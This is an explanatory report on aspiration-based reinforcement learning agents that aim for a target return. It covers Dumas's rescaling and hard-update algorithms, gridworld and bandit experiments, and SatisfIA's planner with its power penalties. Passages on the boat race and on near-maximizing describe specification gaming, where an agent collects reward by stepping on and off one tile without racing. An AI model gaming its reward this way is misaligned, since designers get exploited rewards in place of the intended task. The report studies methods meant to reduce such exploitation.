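If the actions affect only the rewards and not the next state, the expected return is linear in $\lambda$. The value $v$ of the next state is then the same whichever action the agent takes, so the current state has value $(1-\lambda)r_{\min}+\lambda r_{\max}+\gamma v$. Adding up the steps gives a straight line from the lowest to the highest expected return.

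A designer could still find the right $\lambda$ by bisection, since the expected return rises continuously with $\lambda$ from one end of the feasibility interval to the other. Ten steps would determine $\lambda$ to within about a thousandth, but each step needs a training run, and the search would have to be repeated for each new target or environment. Even the right $\lambda$ can add needless randomness. For example, when the task is to buy one apple over two days, the agent has to toss a coin on both days.

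Dumas concludes that a fixed $\lambda$ below 1 guarantees only that the agent doesn't maximize. The agent may still come close enough to maximizing to exploit the reward.

### The test environments

Dumas ran the experiments with the network versions of the algorithms, built on Stable Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms, with its default network. There were three environments:

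- In the iterated bandit, the agent chooses one of several arms in each of a fixed number of rounds. Each arm pays its own average reward plus random noise, and the agent observes only how many rounds it has played.
- The boat race is a small gridworld. The agent gets 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and −1 for every other move. Circling the track is one optimal strategy.
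- The empty grid is a room with a goal square in the corner. An agent that reaches the goal gets $1-0.9\cdot\text{steps}/\text{maximum steps}$, and an agent that runs out of time gets nothing.

Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy has a return of 1. Each point in the plots averages 10 training runs, with 100 evaluation episodes per run.

This average can hide large misses. If five of the ten trained agents always returned 0 and the other five always returned 1, the average would exactly match a target of 0.5, although every agent missed it by 0.5. The shaded bands wouldn't reveal this either, because they show the standard deviation averaged across runs, and here it would be 0 in every run.

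When each agent used a fixed $\lambda$, the return on the bandit rose linearly with $\lambda$, as the theory predicts. In the boat race the curve looked quadratic. It also looked quadratic on the empty grid, but it was noisy and dropped at $\lambda=1$, where the algorithm is an ordinary DQN. Dumas found that the DQN was unstable there and had no time to tune its settings. These results confirm that the same $\lambda$ means different things in different environments.

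The boat race comes from a collection of specification-gaming examples. An agent can collect rewards of 3 and −1 in turn by stepping on and off one arrow tile, without racing. Dumas tested only whether the return matched the target, not whether agents with a target exploited the reward less than a maximizer does, so the experiments don't test the safety argument for the method.

### Rescaling with three learned estimates

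To aim for a number directly, the agent has to rescale its target after every action, which takes the action's interval as well as the next state's. The ends of the next state's interval are easy to get, as the lowest and highest action values in that state. The ends of the action's interval are averages over all the states the action could have led to, and an agent without a model doesn't know their probabilities. Dumas's second algorithm, AR-Q-learning, therefore learns three tables: the agent's own values $Q$, and $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ for the ends of the interval. After each step, the agent updates them with

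$$y_{\min}=r+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad y_{\max}=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad y=(1-\lambda')\,y_{\min}+\lambda'\,y_{\max}.$$

Here $\lambda'$ is a smoothed relative position. If $\lambda_t$ is the position in the current state and $\lambda_{t+1}$ the rescaled one for the next state, then

$$\lambda'=(1-\mu)\,\lambda_{t+1}+\mu\,\lambda_t.$$

With $\mu=0$ there is no smoothing, and with $\mu=1$ the new position has no influence on learning. Dumas added $\mu$ to keep the agent from swinging between maximizing and minimizing. The drawback is that smoothing changes what the agent learns but not the target it acts on. If $\lambda_t=0$, $\lambda_{t+1}=1$ and $\mu=0.5$, the agent maximizes in the next state while its table records the value of aiming for the middle.

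AR-DQN is the same algorithm with three networks in place of the tables. Its memory stores $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_{t+1}$ with each step, so the networks also train on relative positions that the agent calculated from older, worse estimates.

The convergence argument for a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't carry over. The relative position is now

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)},$$

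and early in training all three estimates are close to zero. The formula then divides one small, noisy difference by another, and the result can land anywhere. It also feeds back into $Q$ through $y$, so each estimate depends on the errors of the others. Dumas names this interdependence as a likely source of instability.

### Why maximizing is easier to learn

A maximizer doesn't need accurate values, as long as it ranks the best action first in each state. Suppose every value the apple robot has learned is half its true size, so that it expects 1.5 apples from one pack and 3 from two. A maximizer still walks to the market and buys two packs. A robot that follows Algorithm 1 with a target of 2.5 also walks, because it estimates that walking yields between 1.5 and 3 apples and public transport only between 1 and 2. But at the market it buys two packs with probability $(2.5-1.5)/(3-1.5)=2/3$,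 so it brings home 5 apples on average, twice its target.

Rescaling is sensitive to the ends of the interval in particular. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the amounts by which $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ and $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ fall short of the averages they are meant to estimate. The reward plus the discounted next target then averages

$$E(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\,d_{\min}+\lambda\,d_{\max}.$$

Suppose the robot has learned the market's interval correctly but estimates the upper end for public transport as 3 apples when it is really 4. With a target of 2.5, it calculates $\lambda=(2.5-2)/(3-2)=0.5$ and aims for 4.5 apples at the market. It averages $\tfrac23\cdot4.5=3$ apples, which exceeds the target by $\lambda d_{\max}=0.5$.

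These errors add up over an episode. Without discounting, if both ends are too low by 0.005 at each of 100 steps, the agent can finish 0.5 above its target, on a scale where the best possible return is 1. The formula also shows that the three sets of estimates only have to be consistent with each other. The agent's own $Q$ is a set of targets, and each target can be any number between the two ends, provided that the ends match the next state's values and the values at the last step are right.

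### Hard updates did better in the tests

In Dumas's experiments, the hard update, which subtracts the received reward from the target, gave more stable results than rescaling. Early in training the values are inaccurate, so the rescaled targets are too. By the time the values improve, the agent has nearly stopped exploring and is stuck with a policy that misses the target.

On the bandit, low value estimates made the agent too pessimistic about the return it could reach. Suppose there are ten rounds and two arms, paying 0 and 0.1, so the best return is 1. The agent has a target of 0.5, but it initially estimates that it can collect only between 0 and 0.2. The target lies above every estimate, so the agent picks the better arm. Rescaling then sets its next target between 0 and 0.2, and the rest of the original target is lost. An agent with a target of 0.9 would behave the same way, because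 its target also lies above every estimate.

With a hard update, the agent's target after the first round is 0.4, still above the estimates. The agent keeps collecting reward until none of the target remains, then switches to the arm that gives no reward. Its value estimates are just as wrong, but the rewards it has received correct for the errors, as long as enough rounds remain and it can stop collecting.

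Dumas tried to repair rescaling by carrying the missing amount forward. If $E_{\text{AR}}(s')$ is the rescaled target, the new target becomes

$$E(s')=\frac{E(s)-Q(s,a)}{\gamma}+E_{\text{AR}}(s').$$

In the example, an agent with a target of 0.5 takes an action with an estimated value of 0.2, so it adds the missing 0.3 to its next target. When the agent mixes two actions correctly, the added term is zero on average, so the repaired rule agrees with rescaling in expectation. But because the estimated values start out small, the agent spends the early part of training maximizing. The rule also carries forward differences that come only from the coin toss. If the robot with a target of 2.5 walks, and walking is worth 3, its target at the market is $2.5-3+3=2.5$, which it can't achieve from there.

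To compare the two rules, Dumas introduced a parameter $\rho$ that interpolates between them:

$$E(s')=\frac{E(s)}{\gamma}-(1-\rho)\,\frac{r}{\gamma}+\rho\left(E_{\text{AR}}(s')-\frac{Q(s,a)}{\gamma}\right).$$

This is the hard update when $\rho=0$ and the repaired rescaling when $\rho=1$. If the apple robot had exact values and took public transport with a target of 2.5, its target at the market would be $2.5+1.25\rho$. For $\rho$ up to 0.4, this target is at most 3, so the robot would buy one pack and average 2 apples. Only $\rho=1$ would give the correct average of 2.5.

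Dumas trained agents for ten different targets $e_i$ with each combination of $\rho$ and $\mu$, and measured the error as

$$\mathrm{Err}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\mathbb E\,G_i-e_i\bigr)^2},$$

where $\mathbb E\,G_i$ is the average return of the agent trained for $e_i$. A perfect agent scores 0. For comparison, if the ten targets are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, a maximizer that ignores them scores about 0.59, and an agent that always returns 0.5 scores about 0.32.

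A small $\rho$ was crucial for a low error, while the effect of $\mu$ was harder to predict. Dumas concluded that rescaling needs further refinement. But none of the three environments can show the advantage of rescaling, because their only randomness is the noise in the bandit's rewards. The same action never leads to different states with different prospects, as public transport does for the apple robot. The result shows that rescaling with poorly learned values is worse than the hard update in environments where the hard update works well.

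### Training the bounds separately

Towards the end of the internship, Dumas tried a third algorithm, LRAR-DQN, which is closer to Algorithm 1. It uses the fact that the ends of the intervals can come from any two suitable reference policies. The agent first trains two separate networks at fixed relative positions $\lambda^-<\lambda^+$, which gives the estimates $Q^-$ and $Q^+$. The value of a state under each of them follows from the fixed-$\lambda$ rule, for example

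$$V^+(s)=(1-\lambda^+)\min_a Q^+(s,a)+\lambda^+\max_a Q^+(s,a).$$

The agent doesn't learn its own values at all. It obtains them by clipping its current target to the interval $[Q^-(s,a),\,Q^+(s,a)]$.

Dumas lists several advantages. The two networks no longer depend on each other or on the target, which should make training more stable. People can change the target after training, whereas AR-DQN needs a new training run for each target. Designers can use any learning algorithm to learn the two bounds, and can choose among the action mixtures that hit the target by other criteria, such as safety.

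With $\lambda^-=1/4$ and $\lambda^+=3/4$, the apple robot's interval for public transport is $[2.5,\,3.5]$ and for walking $[3.75,\,5.25]$. If the household wants 2.5 apples on average, the robot can take public transport and buy two packs on a quarter of its visits to the market. If it mixes walking and staying home, it walks on two thirds of days and also buys two packs on a quarter of its visits. With the extreme bounds, Algorithm 1 would always buy one pack when using this mix. The drawback of the narrower bounds is that the starting interval shrinks from $[0,\,6]$ to about $[0.94,\,3.94]$, and the algorithm clips any request outside it.

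Dumas trained the two networks for 100,000 steps and for 1 million steps on the bandit and the boat race. After 100,000 steps, both had settled on their final policies but still underestimated the values. Another 900,000 steps made no difference to agents that used the hard update, while agents that used rescaling improved until they matched the hard-update agents.

A policy can settle long before its values do. In the ten-round bandit, suppose the network starts at zero and each refresh of its copy carries information back one round. After the first refresh, the better arm's estimated value is 0.1 higher than the other's in every round, so a maximizer already plays perfectly. But the estimated value of the whole game is 0.1 instead of 1, and the full value takes about ten refreshes to reach the first round. A real network learns less neatly than this.

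The comparison supports Dumas's explanation that rescaling failed because of inaccurate values, because more training corrected the values and helped only the rule that relies on them. Even so, rescaling needed up to ten times as much training to match a simpler rule on tasks where the two should agree.

### The failure on the empty grid

LRAR-DQN did poorly on the empty grid. Dumas's untested explanation is that the two networks trained on different states. The network with the low relative position seems to have learned mostly to linger in the top-left corner, while the one with the high position learned to reach the exit, so each trained on states that the other rarely visits. The rescaling formula needs both bounds to be accurate in the same state, but an agent with an intermediate target reaches states where at least one of them is unreliable. Dumas proposed continuing to train both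 networks on the states that the combined agent visits.

Other causes are just as plausible. The reward comes only at the end of an episode, which makes values hard to learn, and the ordinary DQN was already unstable in this environment. If the algorithm that learns the bounds doesn't work, the combined agent can't be expected to work either. The task itself has easy solutions for an agent with a target, because it could hit many intermediate targets by taking a longer route. For example, an agent that reaches the goal in half of the permitted steps gets 0.55 before scaling.

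Dumas concluded that the results on bandits were promising but that the implementation wasn't stable enough to be an alternative to maximizing algorithms.

### SatisfIA's planning code

After these problems, Heitzig adapted the planning algorithms from agentmodels.org, an online textbook that models agents as short probabilistic programs. Jacobs and colleagues write that this worked much better than learning, but they give no measurements. They also adopted the working hypothesis that the algorithm for choosing actions must be hard-coded, because a decision rule that emerges from training might maximize something. LRAR-DQN partly meets this condition because a fixed rule chooses the action, although that rule uses bounds supplied by neural networks. A decision transformer doesn't meet it, because the trained network itself chooses the actions.

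SatisfIA's published code for planning in gridworlds extends a library written in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language that runs on JavaScript. The agent takes a number or an interval as its starting target and propagates it by rescaling. In each state it chooses a mixture of actions that meets the target, guided by a weighted sum of penalties. The penalties are for the variance of the return, the distance of the relative position from the middle of the interval, departures from a reference policy, randomness in the agent's behaviour, and "power", measured by the squared width of the interval of returns still within reach.

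For the apple robot, the power penalty would be $6^2=36$ at home before it decides, $3^2=9$ at the market and 0 once the day is over. Staying home scores best because it leaves the robot with nothing to decide. The penalty only influences which mixture the robot picks, so a robot with a target of 2.5 apples still has to go shopping on some days.

The code also penalizes what it calls "messing potential", the greatest unpredictability that the agent could cause from the next state on. Dima and colleagues define a closely related quantity, the disordering potential, and calculate it with a recursion much like the one for the feasibility intervals:

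$$H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)},\qquad H(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(-\log P(s'\mid s,a)+H(s')\bigr),$$

with $H=0$ in terminal states. At the market the robot has two options, so $H=\log2\approx0.69$, and walking there has the same value. Public transport has $\log3\approx1.10$, because the journey itself is uncertain, and staying home has 0. An agent that learns values without a world model can't calculate this, since the formula uses the transition probabilities. Dima and colleagues note that the agent would have to learn these as well.

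SatisfIA's description of the code includes a command that runs the agent in a small gridworld, but it reports no results. The Python code for the paper by Dima and colleagues is also public (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Code for ADT2024 paper*, 2024), and the paper's supplement links to a video of a single gridworld episode. The gridworld example and the video show that the algorithm runs and how its targets move, while the paper's measurements are of how many attempts it takes to find suitable reference policies.

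The lack of measured averages matters little for the planner, since it uses the gridworld itself as its world model and the average is proven to be exact. It matters more for the penalties, because only a comparison can show whether an agent that avoids "power" or "messing potential" behaves more safely than one that doesn't. The published demonstrations include no such comparison.

### Later attempts to learn with a target

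Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the values of the reference policies with standard methods and then use their algorithm unchanged. For a single quantity, they write that preliminary experiments suggest this is viable, but they give no numbers. With several quantities, each candidate for a reference policy would need its own pass of learning. If the number of candidates stays below $2d+1$ for $d$ quantities, as in their simulations, a task with apples, pears and money would take fewer than seven passes on average. The 2019 method by Miryoosefi and colleagues appears to need up to the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ passes for an error below $\epsilon$, or about a hundred for an error of 0.1. Dima and colleagues present the advantage as a possibility, since it depends on their conjecture. Criteria such as the variance, which depend on the agent's later behaviour, would require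 another pass.

Nobody seems to have published a direct follow-up to Dumas's experiments in 2025 or 2026. Recent work on "satisficing" reinforcement learning mostly uses satisficing as a way to maximize better. *Sat-EnQ* (2025) trains a group of small Q-networks under an objective that limits how fast their values can grow, combines them into a larger network, and trains that with an ordinary maximizing algorithm. None of its runs failed catastrophically, while half of the DQN runs did, and its variance was 3.8 times lower. More stable estimates might also help an agent with a target, but limiting the growth of values could make them take longer to reach their true size, which was the obstacle for rescaling. *Adaptive, Satisficing Exploration* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, uses good-enough policies as intermediate steps towards an optimal one.

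Another deep reinforcement learning method, RS², explores until it finds an action whose value exceeds an aspiration level, then keeps taking that action, and resumes exploring if the value falls below the level. It counts how often it has chosen each action to judge how reliable the value estimate is, and adjusts the level for each state according to the gap between the actual and the ideal return. RS² was used to choose a DQN's actions during training on a motion control task and a navigation task. The aspiration level is a threshold for ending the search, so the agent isn't penalized for exceeding it. An apple robot with a level of 2.5 that found a way to bring home six apples every day would have no reason to look for anything else, while Dumas's agents would miss their target by 3.5 with the same result.
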